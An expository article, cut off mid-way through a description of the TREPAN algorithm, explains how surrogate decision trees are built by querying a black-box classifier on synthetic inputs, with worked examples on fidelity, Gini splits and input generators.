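# Surrogate decision trees: explaining a black-box classifier by regenerating and relabelling its training data

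## The task and the basic procedure

A surrogate decision tree is a small, readable model that matches the outputs of a larger, unreadable model as closely as possible. The larger model is a classifier, a program that takes the description of a case (a loan application, a patient's test results) and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" or "refuse". Developers build classifiers by fitting them to past cases. The most accurate are often neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of weighted sums, or random forests, which pool the votes of many decision trees. Both are very hard to read. A black-box classifier is a trained classifier that the investigator uses only by supplying inputs and observing the labels it returns.

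Some classifiers are black boxes because a company sells access to the model without releasing it. But even with all the parameters available, a model is often hard to understand. Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), gives three reasons: typical networks of the time had hundreds or thousands of parameters, the effect of one feature could depend on the values of several others, and a concept the network had learned was often spread over many internal units.

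A decision tree is easy to follow by comparison. It starts at the top with a question about the input, called a split, such as "is income above 70?". Each answer leads down a branch to either another split or a leaf, which gives the class. The path from the top to a leaf is a list of conditions joined by "and". Every possible input ends in exactly one leaf, which Craven counts as an advantage over loose sets of rules, since these can leave some inputs uncovered. However, Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2025) note in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, a review covering 132 extraction methods, that even models considered interpretable become harder to understand as the problem grows.

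There are two reasons to explain the black box instead of replacing it with a tree trained on the original cases. First, the black box may be more accurate. On all six classification tasks in Craven's thesis, neural networks beat the trees that C4.5, a standard tree learner, built directly from the training data. In diagnosing heart disease, the network was 84.5% accurate and the tree 74.6%. Second, the classifier may already be in use, so people need to understand the classifier itself. For example, an auditor wants to know how a bank's classifier treats applicants, including its mistakes, but a tree trained on the bank's historical loans describes those loans rather than the classifier. The auditor also wants a global account, meaning one that covers the classifier's behaviour over the whole range of inputs and not just the reasons for a single refusal.

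The training data may also be unavailable. Records get lost, and hospitals and banks often cannot release theirs. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces sensitive records with synthetic ones to protect privacy, but someone still has to fit the generator to the private data. An investigator with no records can use plausible ranges for each feature, as in the loan example below.

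### Four steps

1. Generate inputs. Choose a probability distribution over possible inputs (the generating distribution) and draw, say, a few thousand synthetic inputs from it.
2. Query. Send each synthetic input to the black-box classifier and write down the label that comes back. One input sent in this way is a query, and the inputs together with their labels are the regenerated data.
3. Train a tree. Run an ordinary decision-tree learner on the regenerated data, treating the classifier's labels as if they were the truth.
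4. Check agreement. Draw new inputs that played no part in step 3, run both models on them, and count how often the two labels match.

An investigator who could query every possible input would not need to sample. Craven thinks querying them all might work for small, finite problems, which are rare in practice. Twenty yes/no features give about a million inputs, and one real-valued feature such as income gives infinitely many.

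The procedure is attractive because labels are easy to obtain. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a black-box classifier can label any combination of features, including combinations absent from its training data, whereas a tree trained on real records is limited to the records that exist. This matters most near the bottom of a tree, because every split divides the examples and the lower splits in ordinary tree learning therefore rest on very few of them. Extra queries to the classifier can add labelled examples at these nodes, and TREPAN, the algorithm of Craven's thesis, makes such queries while the tree is still growing.

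A shorter version skips step 1. *ReasonX* (2026) shows it in five lines of Python that train a neural network, use it to predict labels for its own training inputs, and fit a tree of at most three levels to those predictions. This version needs the training inputs, and the tree has no evidence about regions that contain none of them.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Step 4 measures fidelity: the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the surrogate and the black-box classifier agree. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model agrees with the true label. Write *f* for the black-box classifier, *t* for the tree, *y* for the true label, and let *x* be an input drawn from a distribution *D*. Then

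fidelity of *t* = P( *t*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) )

accuracy of *t* = P( *t*(*x*) = *y* )

Fidelity and accuracy can both change when *D* changes. Measuring fidelity requires only more queries to the black box, but measuring accuracy requires real outcomes. A synthetic applicant never received a loan, so nobody can find out whether they would have repaid it.

Fidelity and accuracy can differ widely, as Craven's results on faults in local telephone lines show. The black box was an ensemble of 20 neural networks with an accuracy of 65.3% on held-out cases. The extracted tree agreed with the ensemble on 89.3% of cases but with the true fault on only 63.3%. Fidelity does put some limits on accuracy. The tree and ensemble disagreed on 10.7% of cases, so the tree's accuracy would have been 54.6% if the ensemble had been right in all of those cases, and 76.0% if the tree had been. Fidelity alone does not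 determine where in that range the tree's accuracy lies.

A surrogate's accuracy can even exceed its fidelity. In *Concept Tree*, Renard, Woloszko and colleagues (2019) trained a random forest to predict from economic indicators whether US unemployment would fall, and the forest was right 82% of the time. One of their surrogate trees had 69% accuracy and 76% fidelity, and another had 75% accuracy and 74% fidelity. The figures varied by several points between test runs, so the second tree's one-point difference means nothing by itself, but it does show that neither number can be used in place of the other.

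Fidelity matters most when the tree is meant to explain the classifier. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018) calls it arguably the most important property of an explanation model, since an explanation that gets the classifier's answers wrong cannot be a valid explanation of them. If a classifier wrongly refuses some group of applicants, a faithful tree refuses them too, which lets an auditor see the error, whereas a tree that happened to accept them would be more accurate but would hide it.

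### Growing a tree by hand

Step 3 needs a rule for choosing splits. A good split sorts the examples so that each side contains mostly one class, and Gini impurity is a common measure of how far a node is from that. If a share *p*ₖ of the examples at a node belongs to class *k*, then

*G* = 1 − Σ *p*ₖ²

The value equals the chance that two examples drawn independently from the node belong to different classes. It is zero when all examples have the same class. With two classes, it peaks at 0.5 when both are equally common.

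CART (classification and regression trees) is a widely used learner from 1984 that works with this measure. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) describes CART as searching over features and split points together for the largest reduction in impurity, which is the parent node's impurity minus the average impurity of its two children, weighted by their shares of the examples. CART then repeats the search inside each child. It stops at a node when all the examples there have the same class, or when any further split would leave a child with too few examples. The method is greedy because it chooses the best immediate split without considering what later splits it makes possible, and never revises that choice.

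Take a black-box classifier that approves a loan when income is above 70 and debt is below 10. The investigator does not know this. Synthetic incomes are uniform between 0 and 100, synthetic debts are uniform between 0 and 20, and the two are independent. An applicant has a 0.3 chance of passing the income condition and a 0.5 chance of passing the debt condition, so the classifier approves 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 of the synthetic applicants. With so many applicants that sampling error disappears, the impurity at the root is

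1 − 0.15² − 0.85² = 1 − 0.0225 − 0.7225 = 0.255

A split on income at 70 puts 0.7 of the applicants on the lower side, where all are refused and the impurity is zero. Half of the 0.3 on the upper side have low debt and are approved, so the impurity there is 0.5. The weighted average is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. A split on debt at 10 is worse. The high-debt half is pure, but in the low-debt half the classifier approves 30% and refuses 70%, which gives an impurity of 1 − 0.09 − 0.49 = 0.42 and a weighted average of 0.21. CART also has to try other thresholds, and the table includes two of them.

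| Candidate split | Side with more approvals: share, impurity | Other side: share, impurity | Weighted impurity | Reduction from 0.255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income above 50 | 0.5, 0.42 | 0.5, 0 | 0.210 | 0.045 |
| income above 70 | 0.3, 0.50 | 0.7, 0 | 0.150 | 0.105 |
| income above 80 | 0.2, 0.50 | 0.8, 0.117 | 0.194 | 0.061 |
| debt below 10 | 0.5, 0.42 | 0.5, 0 | 0.210 | 0.045 |

Income at 70 wins. The lower side is pure and becomes a leaf. On the upper side, a split on debt at 10 separates the approved from the refused completely, the impurity falls from 0.5 to zero, and the tree is finished:

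- Is income above 70?
  - No: refuse (70% of synthetic applicants)
  - Yes: is debt below 10?
    - Yes: approve (15%)
    - No: refuse (15%)

Fidelity is 100% on this generating distribution. A real run uses a finite sample, so the thresholds fall between neighbouring sampled values, for example at 69.8, and a thin band of applicants gets the wrong label.

The example also shows why the learner does not choose splits by counting errors. A tree with a single leaf that refuses everybody disagrees with the classifier on 15% of applicants. Splitting on income still leaves 15% wrong, even with the best label on each side, because the upper side is evenly divided. Splitting on debt first would also leave 15% wrong. A greedy learner that counted errors would therefore have no basis for making either split. Gini impurity does fall after the income split, because all the approvals are now in less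 than a third of the applicants, where one more split can isolate them.

### From searching for rules to learning them

Attempts to get readable rules out of neural networks go back to the late 1980s, and many of the early ones treated the task as a search. The program proposed one rule after another, such as "if A and not B, then class 1", and tested each against the network. Each yes/no feature can appear in a rule, appear negated, or be absent, so *n* features allow 3ⁿ candidate rules, or about 3.5 billion for twenty features. Saito and Nakano, whose 1988 method Craven describes, limited the search by capping the number of conditions in a rule and considering only combinations that occurred in the training set. Because of the cap, their test could accept rules that were too general.

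Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, recast the task as a learning problem. Ordinary machine learning infers an unknown function from examples of its behaviour. Here, "the target concept is the function computed by the network" (quoted by Ras and colleagues), and the learner, unusually, can query that function. In their experiments, this approach was more efficient than conventional search.

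The 1994 method did not yet follow the four-step procedure. It produced a set of rules, and Craven's thesis explains that its queries were more demanding because each tested whether all the inputs in some region belong to a given class. This is easy to determine for a network with one layer but hard for deeper networks, and the technique Craven suggests, which pushes ranges of values through the layers, needs access to the weights. Craven and Shavlik introduced the later TREPAN algorithm in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It grows a tree and queries one input at a time, so it can query any classifier that can be run.

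Andrews and colleagues named this family of methods "pedagogical" in 1995. A pedagogical method uses only the classifier's outputs, while a decompositional method works from the network's internals. In an example from Craven's thesis, a single unit has five yes/no inputs with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and it switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds 9. If inputs 1 and 2 are on and input 5 is off, the sum is at least 10 whatever the other two inputs are. The rule "1 and 2 on, 5 off" can therefore be proved valid without querying the network. For a network with several layers, a decompositional method derives such rules for each unit and then chains them.

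The chaining causes problems because many of these methods have to treat each internal unit as either on or off, while Craven observes that units in trained networks often use intermediate values. The search for rules also grows exponentially with the number of features, which is why, according to *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), decompositional methods typically scale only to very small networks. Researchers still distinguish decompositional from pedagogical methods and work on both. In *Bern2Edge*, Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite TREPAN as the pedagogical example and develop a method that derives rules from the shapes of a network's internal functions.

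A pedagogical method works unchanged on a neural network, a random forest or a commercial service whose internals are hidden, but its results are less certain than those derived from a model's weights. The weights in the five-input example are enough to prove the rule for every input it covers. A query gives the label of only one input, so the surrogate tree's labels for any other input are extrapolations from the sample.

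## Generating the synthetic inputs

The distribution used to generate the inputs determines which parts of the black-box classifier's behaviour a surrogate tree can describe. The simplest approach is to generate the whole dataset before training the tree. Some generators need only a plausible range for each feature, while others need a large set of real records.

### Uniform sampling

Uniform sampling draws each feature independently and evenly between that feature's minimum and maximum. It can generate any number of inputs, spread over a box with one dimension per feature.

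One weakness of uniform sampling is that a class can be common among real cases but fill very little of the box. Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2020), in *Copying Machine Learning Classifiers*, call this volume imbalance. Suppose a classifier assigns class A only when each of six features lies in a particular fifth of its range. Class A then fills 0.2⁶ = 0.000064 of the box, so a million uniform inputs contain about 64 examples of it. In Unceta and colleagues' analysis, the sampling error of the measured disagreement has a term proportional to 1/√(*Np*) for each class, where *N* is the number of samples and *p* is the class's share of the box. With a million samples, 1/√(*Np*) is 1/8 for class A and about 1/1000 for everything else.

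They correct this by drawing inputs until every class has the same number of examples. Volume imbalance occurred in three of the 60 datasets they tested, and balancing largely corrected it. But a balanced sample no longer follows the uniform distribution, so agreement measured on it gives class A far more weight than its share of the box warrants.

### Impossible combinations

Uniform sampling also ignores correlations between features. For example, if applicants are aged 20 to 60 and cannot have started work before 20, their years of work never exceed their age minus 20. An investigator who draws age evenly between 20 and 60 and years of work evenly between 0 and 40 will generate impossible applicants half the time, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years of work. With ten such constraints on separate pairs of features, fewer than one synthetic applicant in a thousand would satisfy them all.

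The classifier labels impossible applicants like any others, and the tree learner has to fit those labels. Suppose the classifier approves applicants who are over 30 and have worked for more than 10 years. Every possible applicant with more than 10 years of work is over 30, so a tree with a single split on years of work matches the classifier on all possible applicants. On the uniform sample, that tree mislabels everyone aged 30 or less with more than 10 years of work, which is 0.25 × 0.75 = 18.75% of the sample.

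CART therefore adds a split on age. At the root, the age and work splits reduce Gini impurity equally, so which comes first depends on random variation in the sample, and the finished tree may begin by refusing everyone aged 30 or under. Such a tree describes the classifier correctly, but the age condition never changes the outcome for a real applicant and uses up a split that a small tree may need elsewhere.

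Sampling features independently can still produce impossible combinations even when each feature's distribution is correct. If real ages were spread evenly and everyone had worked without a break since age 20, years of work would be spread evenly too. Drawing independently from those two distributions would therefore give the same half-impossible sample.

For data with many features, Unceta and colleagues recommend sampling from a normal distribution instead of a uniform one, because the share of uniform samples that fall where there is no real data grows with the number of features. Normal sampling requires a mean and standard deviation for each feature and puts most inputs near typical values, but drawing each feature independently still ignores correlations between features.

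### Altering real records

In 1996, Breiman and Shang generated synthetic inputs from real training records, which already contain the correlations between features. They used these inputs to replace an ensemble of trees with a single "born-again" tree whose accuracy was close to the ensemble's. Their generator copies a random training record and goes through its features one by one. With a fixed probability *p*, it replaces the feature's value with the value of the same feature in another random record. The ensemble then labels the altered record.

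The choice of *p* is a compromise between preserving the correlations between features and producing new records. Any two features of a synthetic record both keep their original values with probability (1 − *p*)². At *p* = 0.25 this is 56%, so more than half of the age and work pairs come unchanged from one real person. With 20 features, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of the records keep all their original values. At *p* = 1, every value comes from a different random record and the correlations are gone. At *p* = 0, the method only repeats the training set. Whatever the value of *p*, the method only uses values found in real records, so it cannot show how the classifier treats incomes above the highest one on file.

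### Density estimates and oversampling

A density estimate is a formula, fitted to real records, for how common each combination of features is. Kernel density estimation places a bell-shaped bump over each record and adds the bumps together. To sample from this estimate, the generator picks a record at random and adds noise to its features. Very small noise produces near-copies of existing records, while large noise produces inputs with impossible combinations of features. A Gaussian mixture summarises the records with a few larger bumps, each of which can have its own correlations between features, and the investigator has to choose how many.

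Some extraction methods estimate the density of each feature separately. *Pedagogical Rule Extraction for Learning Interpretable Models* (Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm, 2021) lists TREPAN among them. Separate estimates need fewer records than a joint estimate but, like other forms of independent sampling, can produce impossible records, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

Oversampling methods were developed for classification when one class is rare. SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) takes an example of the rare class, picks one of its nearest neighbours in that class, and creates a new example between them. To make general-purpose inputs with it, Arzamasov and colleagues treat all the real examples as the rare class and a set of uniform inputs as the common one. In the version they describe, each feature gets its own random position between the two neighbours.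 Two real applicants aged 30 and 40, with 8 and 18 years of work, can therefore produce one aged 31 with 17 years of work, who would have started at 14. Such distortions are smaller when neighbours are close together, which requires plenty of data.

A related method, MUNGE, adds noise to a real example in proportion to its distance from its nearest neighbour, so the noise is small where records are dense.

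ALPA, an extraction method, concentrates its synthetic inputs around the decision boundary, where the classifier's label changes. It selects the real examples the classifier is least certain about, finds the nearest example with a different predicted class for each, and creates new inputs on the line between the two. Selecting examples by certainty requires the classifier to return probabilities, but many black boxes return only a label.

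### Learned generators

An investigator with many records can train a neural network to generate more. A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses each record into a few random numbers, and a decoder, which turns numbers like these back into a record. After training, the investigator draws new random numbers and decodes them. *Interpreting decision boundaries of deep neural networks* (2019), a Stellenbosch University master's thesis, proposes generating extra inputs this way and labelling them with the network being explained, so that the tree learner has enough examples.

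Learned generators are most useful for data such as images, where nearly every random combination of pixel values is noise. Unceta and colleagues say that copying a classifier for such data would generally require the training data, on which an autoencoder could be trained to generate suitable inputs.

On tabular data, a learned generator can do worse than uniform sampling. *Generative Trees* (2022) tested CT-GAN, a generator trained to produce rows that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The experiment trained classifiers on the generated rows and tested them on real ones. In four cases, CT-GAN did significantly worse than uniform sampling. The generated rows included the labels, so the result does not directly measure how CT-GAN would perform if a black box supplied them, but it does show that a generator can miss the basic structure of a dataset even after training on it.

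### Searching for informative inputs

Other methods use the classifier's outputs to decide where to sample. Krishnan, Sivakumar and Bhattacharya (1999), in *Extracting decision trees from trained neural networks*, used a genetic algorithm to find prototypes, which are inputs that represent a class. The algorithm queried the network and repeatedly recombined and altered the best candidates in a population. Krishnan et al. then selected a subset of the prototypes and built a tree from them with a standard learner such as ID3 or C5.0.

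The method can yield a small, clean dataset, but typical examples show little about where one class ends and another begins. Arzamasov and colleagues describe the generator as doing almost the opposite of ALPA's, and they left it out of their experiments because they found its description unclear. Suppose the search for the loan classifier returned approved applicants with incomes around 90 and debts around 3, and refused ones with incomes around 40 and debts around 15. An income threshold between these two groups would separate them perfectly, and so would a debt threshold. The tree learner would therefore stop after one split, with no evidence that the classifier uses both features.

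In *Sampling Unknown Decision Functions to Build Classifier Copies*, Unceta, Palacios and colleagues (2019) instead search for the decision boundary using only labels. Their boundary sampling method draws inputs uniformly at random until two have different labels. It then queries the midpoint between them, keeps the half of the line on which the label changes, and repeats until the two ends are very close together. From there it moves along the boundary in small steps, crossing from side to side. Half of the final dataset comes from this search, and they sample the rest at random so that no region goes unexplored.

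The other method, Bayesian sampling, keeps an estimate of how uncertain the label is at every point and queries where the uncertainty is high, with extra weight near apparent boundaries. On six datasets, with small neural networks as the black boxes, Bayesian sampling worked best with few queries, and boundary sampling suited linear problems. With enough samples, the copies converged whichever method produced the inputs.

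### The copying framework

That convergence is what the theory of copying predicts. Unceta and colleagues define copying as building a new model that reproduces the decisions of an existing one, without access to its parameters or training data. With *f* and *t* as before and *P*ᴢ for the generating distribution, their fidelity error is the expected disagreement between the models:

*R*(*t*) = E[ ℓ( *t*(*z*), *f*(*z*) ) ], with *z* drawn from *P*ᴢ

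Here ℓ measures the disagreement on a single input. If ℓ is 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match, then *R*(*t*) is one minus the fidelity on *P*ᴢ.

One difference between copying a classifier and ordinary learning is that regenerated data are always separable, meaning that some function gets every label right. A bank's records may contain two applicants with identical features, one who repaid and one who defaulted, and no classifier can be right about both. A deterministic black-box classifier gives identical inputs the same label, so its labels cannot conflict in this way. A tree that keeps splitting until every leaf holds one example therefore reaches zero error on the regenerated data.

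The other difference is that the investigator can always make more data. Once the surrogate fits every labelled input, it errs only on inputs it has not seen. These errors become rarer as the sample grows, and Unceta and colleagues conclude that a copy can in theory reproduce the classifier without loss. Growing the tree fully is also less risky than usual, because the regenerated labels contain only the classifier's own behaviour and not the noise that a tree would memorise in a real dataset.

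All this assumes that the surrogate has enough capacity, meaning that its family of models includes sufficiently complicated functions. In *A Scalable and Efficient Iterative Method for Copying Machine Learning Classifiers*, Statuto, Unceta and colleagues (2022) state that zero error on any synthetic dataset is guaranteed if that family contains the classifier itself. Small trees rarely meet this condition. Suppose a classifier approves a loan whenever income exceeds debt, and both are uniform between 0 and 100. The boundary is diagonal, but an ordinary tree splits only horizontally or vertically, so it can only approximate the boundary with a staircase. If it cuts income into *k* equal bands and then splits each band once on debt, it has 2*k* leaves and mislabels 1/(4*k*) of the applicants, which is 6.25% with 8 leaves and 1% with 50. More queries would place the thresholds more precisely,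 but a tree with finitely many leaves would still mislabel some applicants.

The problem gets worse with more features. Unceta and colleagues drew a million uniform inputs for each of their 60 datasets and grew trees until every leaf held one sample. On many datasets the copies were nearly perfect. For example, on a breast cancer dataset the tree agreed with the original classifier on all the real data to two decimal places. On two datasets about the smell of molecules, each with 166 features, the black box was a linear classifier, and the trees failed:

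| Dataset | Black-box accuracy | Tree copy: accuracy | Tree copy: disagreement on real data | Logistic copy: accuracy | Logistic copy: disagreement on real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| musk-1 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| musk-2 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

Logistic regression, which draws a linear boundary as the classifier does, copied it almost exactly from samples of a million points. Samples of that size were far too small for a tree, even a very large one. Unceta and colleagues suggest that a million points are too few for such complex data, but the logistic regression result shows that the number needed depends on the shape of boundary the model draws.

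A tree that closely matches the black box on synthetic inputs may also match it poorly on real ones if the two are distributed differently. In a test on 1,328 mortgage applicants in Mexico, Unceta and colleagues copied a scoring system with a tree that used the 19 original features. The tree disagreed with the system on 3.5% of synthetic applicants and 15% of real ones. They expect that more samples near the decision boundary would reduce the error.

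Statuto and colleagues reduce the number of samples by alternating between sampling and fitting, and by discarding inputs that the copy already classifies with confidence. In their tests on 58 problems, this approach used 85–93% fewer samples than the single-pass method.

### Labelling with distances

A label shows which side of the boundary an input is on, but not how far from it. Jiménez and Pujol (2026), in *Smoothing the Black-Box*, replace each label with a signed distance. For a classifier with classes +1 and −1, the new target is

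ℓ(*s*) = *f*(*s*) × ξ(*s*)

where ξ(*s*) is the distance from input *s* to the nearest input with the opposite label. Take the original loan classifier, which approves incomes above 70 with debts below 10, and count one unit of income and one unit of debt as the same distance. An approved applicant with income 71 and debt 2 gets +1. One with income 95 and debt 2 gets +8, because the shortest way to a refusal is 8 more units of debt. A refused applicant with income 60 and debt 2 gets −10. The copy learns to predict these numbers, and the sign of its prediction is the class.

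The black box does not output distances, so Jiménez and Pujol estimate them with extra queries. Their first algorithm surrounds an input with a cloud of points, labels them all, moves to the nearest point with a different label, and repeats with a smaller cloud. For 1,000 inputs, clouds of 100 points and five rounds, it can take 501,000 queries. The second algorithm groups the inputs so that neighbours share a cloud. With 100 groups of ten inputs and a cloud of 100 points per group, it takes 11,000 queries.

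They also raise the distance to a power α. At α = 0 the targets are the ordinary labels, and as α grows the copy smooths out more of the small irregularities in the black box's boundary. This can make the copy more accurate than a black box that has overfitted its training data, but the copy no longer shows those irregularities. In tests with a million synthetic points and α = 1, the largest neural-network copies made 17% fewer classification errors than copies trained on labels, but their fidelity error was 6% higher. Choosing the best α for each case improved both measures for neural networks.

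Jiménez and Pujol tested gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many trees, but did not test single trees. Gradient boosting's fidelity error rose by 60% at α = 1 and by 14% even at the best α. They attribute this to tree-based models having difficulty predicting smoothly varying quantities. The estimated distances also became less reliable as the number of features increased. On this evidence, distance labels are a poor choice for someone who wants a small tree that shows what the classifier does, including its irregularities.

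### Comparing generators on small datasets

PRELIM, a framework by Arzamasov and colleagues, tests many of these generators in the same way. It trains a black box on a small set of real examples, fits a generator to the same examples, and uses the black box to label the generated inputs. It then trains a readable model on both the real and generated data. The main aim is to make the readable model more accurate, but the experiments also measured fidelity for trees and classification rules.

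The team removed the categorical features from 30 datasets and gave each method only 100 or 400 real examples. They repeated this for 25 splits of each dataset into training and test data. The black boxes were random forests and boosted trees. For decision trees, most generators brought the training set to a total of 100,000 examples. One version of the tree had at most eight leaves, and another had a leaf count chosen by cross-validation, which tests each option on examples held out from training.

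Four generators improved both accuracy and fidelity with little change in tree size: kernel density estimation on all features jointly, a variant that samples from a ball around each real example, MUNGE, and SMOTE. All four place new inputs close to real ones. With 400 real examples, uniform sampling, independent normal sampling, separate density estimates for each feature, and ALPA's boundary-focused generator tended to make these trees less accurate than training on the real examples alone. Almost all the generators helped when the trees could grow large, so earlier studies that did not limit tree size could easily have missed the difference.

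The next table counts how often trees trained with joint kernel density estimation were more accurate than trees trained only on the real examples.

| Black box | Real examples | At most 8 leaves: wins / draws / losses | Tuned leaf count: wins / draws / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 100 | 570 / 17 / 161 | 464 / 104 / 180 |
| Boosted trees | 400 | 527 / 4 / 219 | 460 / 90 / 200 |
| Random forest | 100 | 578 / 6 / 164 | 483 / 78 / 187 |
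| Random forest | 400 | 540 / 1 / 209 | 479 / 64 / 207 |

The eight-leaf trees won 70–77% of the comparisons. On average, regenerated data closed 17–41% of the accuracy gap between the black box and a tree trained on the real examples. The roughly 750 comparisons in each row come from only 30 datasets, so they are not fully independent. But the pattern also held for two rule learners, IREP and RIPPER, which won 65–80% of their comparisons.

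When Arzamasov and colleagues replaced the generated inputs with fewer, real unlabelled examples, the models tended to be even more accurate. This is good evidence that realistic combinations of features matter more than the number of inputs, at least for accuracy on real cases.

### NeuroRule: real and random inputs compared

Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, tested what happens when no real inputs are available. Their surrogate is a set of if-then rules instead of a tree. A condition compares a feature with a threshold or with another feature, possibly after multiplying it or raising it to a power. Each rule whose conditions hold adds a weighted vote for a class, and the surrogate predicts the class with the largest total. If no rule applies, a default rule supplies the class.

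A genetic algorithm finds the rules. It starts with a population of 100 rule sets and runs for 200 generations. In each generation it combines rule sets, for example by joining the first part of one to the last part of another, and makes random changes to thresholds, conditions and whole rules. It discards changes that create contradictions, such as "age below 20 and age above 30". The search maximises fidelity, the share of the chosen inputs on which a rule set gives the same label as the neural network.

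When agreement is its only objective, this search produces rule sets that are hard to read. On heart disease data, they averaged between 75 and 132 conditions, depending on how much of the data the network had seen. Kodavanti and colleagues added a second objective of minimising the total number of conditions. The algorithm then favours rule sets that no other set beats on both agreement and length. The average fell to between 5 and 7 conditions for heart disease, 6 and 14 for diabetes, and 1.5 and 2.5 for breast cancer. Accuracy on data within the network's training range rose by about 0.02 in two of the nine comparisons and changed by less than 0.01 in the rest.

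The experiments used three medical datasets. For each, the network was trained on cases from the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the distribution, and the remaining cases, which had extreme values, formed a separate test set. The published results give accuracy against the true diagnosis, not fidelity to the network. On extreme breast cancer cases with the 80% range, the rules were 90.9% accurate and the network 75.9%. Kodavanti and colleagues rightly count this as better generalisation. But two models whose accuracies differ by 15 percentage points must disagree on at least 15% of cases, so the rules are a poor account of what the network does on these cases.

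To simulate lost training data, Kodavanti and colleagues drew random inputs between each feature's minimum and maximum, had the network label them, and evolved new rules on the result. These runs did not use the second objective, so they do not show whether short rule sets survive the loss of real inputs. With the 80% range, accuracy within that range fell from 0.947 to 0.927 for breast cancer, from 0.900 to 0.835 for heart disease, and from 0.720 to 0.691 for diabetes. All nine comparisons show a fall:

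| Dataset | Training range | Accuracy, rules from real inputs | Accuracy, rules from random inputs | Fall | Network's accuracy on extreme cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 80% | 0.947 | 0.927 | 0.020 | 0.759 |
| | 90% | 0.938 | 0.883 | 0.055 | 0.887 |
| | 95% | 0.899 | 0.824 | 0.075 | 0.987 |
| Heart disease | 80% | 0.900 | 0.835 | 0.065 | 0.777 |
| | 90% | 0.876 | 0.833 | 0.043 | 0.744 |
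| | 95% | 0.886 | 0.849 | 0.037 | 0.719 |
| Diabetes | 80% | 0.720 | 0.691 | 0.029 | 0.692 |
| | 90% | 0.712 | 0.705 | 0.007 | 0.697 |
| | 95% | 0.721 | 0.711 | 0.010 | 0.717 |

Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network is unreliable where it saw little data, and that rules evolved on random inputs copy its mistakes there. If so, the rules' accuracy should fall most on datasets where the network does worst on extreme cases. For breast cancer and heart disease, the order is reversed. The largest fall, 0.075, occurs on a dataset where the network is 98.7% accurate on extreme cases.

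This test is inconclusive because the extreme cases are still real patients, while many random inputs are combinations that no patient could have. In the breast cancer data, for example, drawing the area and perimeter of cell nuclei independently can produce a perimeter too short to enclose the area. The network may behave erratically on such impossible patients, for whom no true diagnosis exists, even if it does well on unusual ones.

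Part of the fall is certainly because the rules agree less often with the network. With the 80% range, the network classified every breast cancer test case within the range correctly, so the rules' accuracy on those cases equals their fidelity. Their disagreement with the network rose from 5.3% to 7.3% of cases.

A shortage of samples could explain this. Kodavanti and colleagues generated only one random input per original record, so the breast cancer dataset had 569 random inputs with 30 features each. Splitting each feature into a high half and a low half gives more than a billion combinations. Diabetes, by far the largest dataset, had the smallest falls with the 90% and 95% ranges, which fits this explanation, although the datasets differ in other ways. Repeating the experiment with a million random inputs, and reporting agreement with the network on real patients, would show how much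 of the loss comes from the small sample.

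## Querying the classifier while the tree grows

Even a very large set of synthetic inputs can leave a tree learner short of examples deep in the tree. A node that one input in 1,000 reaches gets about ten examples from a dataset of 10,000. If the classifier approves half of the inputs at that node, the approval share among ten of them has a standard error of √(0.25/10), or about 16 percentage points. The learner may have to compare hundreds of candidate splits on those ten examples, and some will separate the labels well by chance.

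To choose the split from 1,000 examples instead, an investigator who draws inputs blindly must draw about a million and discard all but those 1,000. The investigator doesn't have to query the classifier on the discarded inputs, since the splits above the node determine which inputs reach it. But a node five even splits deeper would need about 32 million draws.

The alternative is to draw only inputs that reach the node. Suppose the path to it requires income above 90, debt below 2 and age below 24. Suppose also that the three features are independent, with income uniform over 0 to 100, debt over 0 to 20 and age over 20 to 60. Each condition holds for a tenth of applicants, so about one unrestricted draw in 1,000 meets all three. If income is instead drawn between 90 and 100, debt between 0 and 2, and age between 20 and 24, every draw reaches the node. In real data the features are rarely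 independent, and the main difficulty is keeping the drawn values consistent with one another.

### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik published TREPAN in 1996. The algorithm keeps a queue of leaves that it may still split. For each leaf, it stores the training examples that reach that leaf and the conditions on the path from the root. Craven's thesis describes a fuller version of the algorithm.

1. Query the classifier for the label of every training example, and start with a tree of one leaf.
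2. Take from the queue the leaf where the tree and the classifier disagree on the most inputs.
3. Choose a split for that leaf, using the training examples there and enough synthetic inputs to bring the total up to a fixed minimum.
4. Create two new leaves, generate synthetic inputs for each in the same way, and label each with its most common class.
5. Put each new leaf in the queue unless a statistical test indicates that it contains only one class. Return to step 2 until the queue is empty or the tree reaches its size limit.

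The minimum was 1,000 examples per node in the 1996 experiments and 10,000 in the thesis. With a minimum of 1,000, a leaf with 60 training examples gets 940 synthetic ones. The heart disease data contain only 303 patients, so with a minimum of 10,000, at least 97% of the examples are synthetic even at the root.

To generate an input for a leaf, TREPAN draws each feature separately from its distribution in the training data, restricted to the values that the path allows. This loses the correlations between features. The thesis version recovers some of them by estimating the distributions again from the training examples that reach the leaf, and it uses the new distributions if they differ significantly from those higher up the tree. For example, real applicants below a split on "age 30 or under" have at most 10 years of work, so TREPAN stops generating 25-year-olds with 30 years of work. It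 can still generate a 21-year-old with nine years of work, because it still draws the two features separately.

The ranking in step 2 uses the score

score(*N*) = reach(*N*) × (1 − fidelity(*N*))

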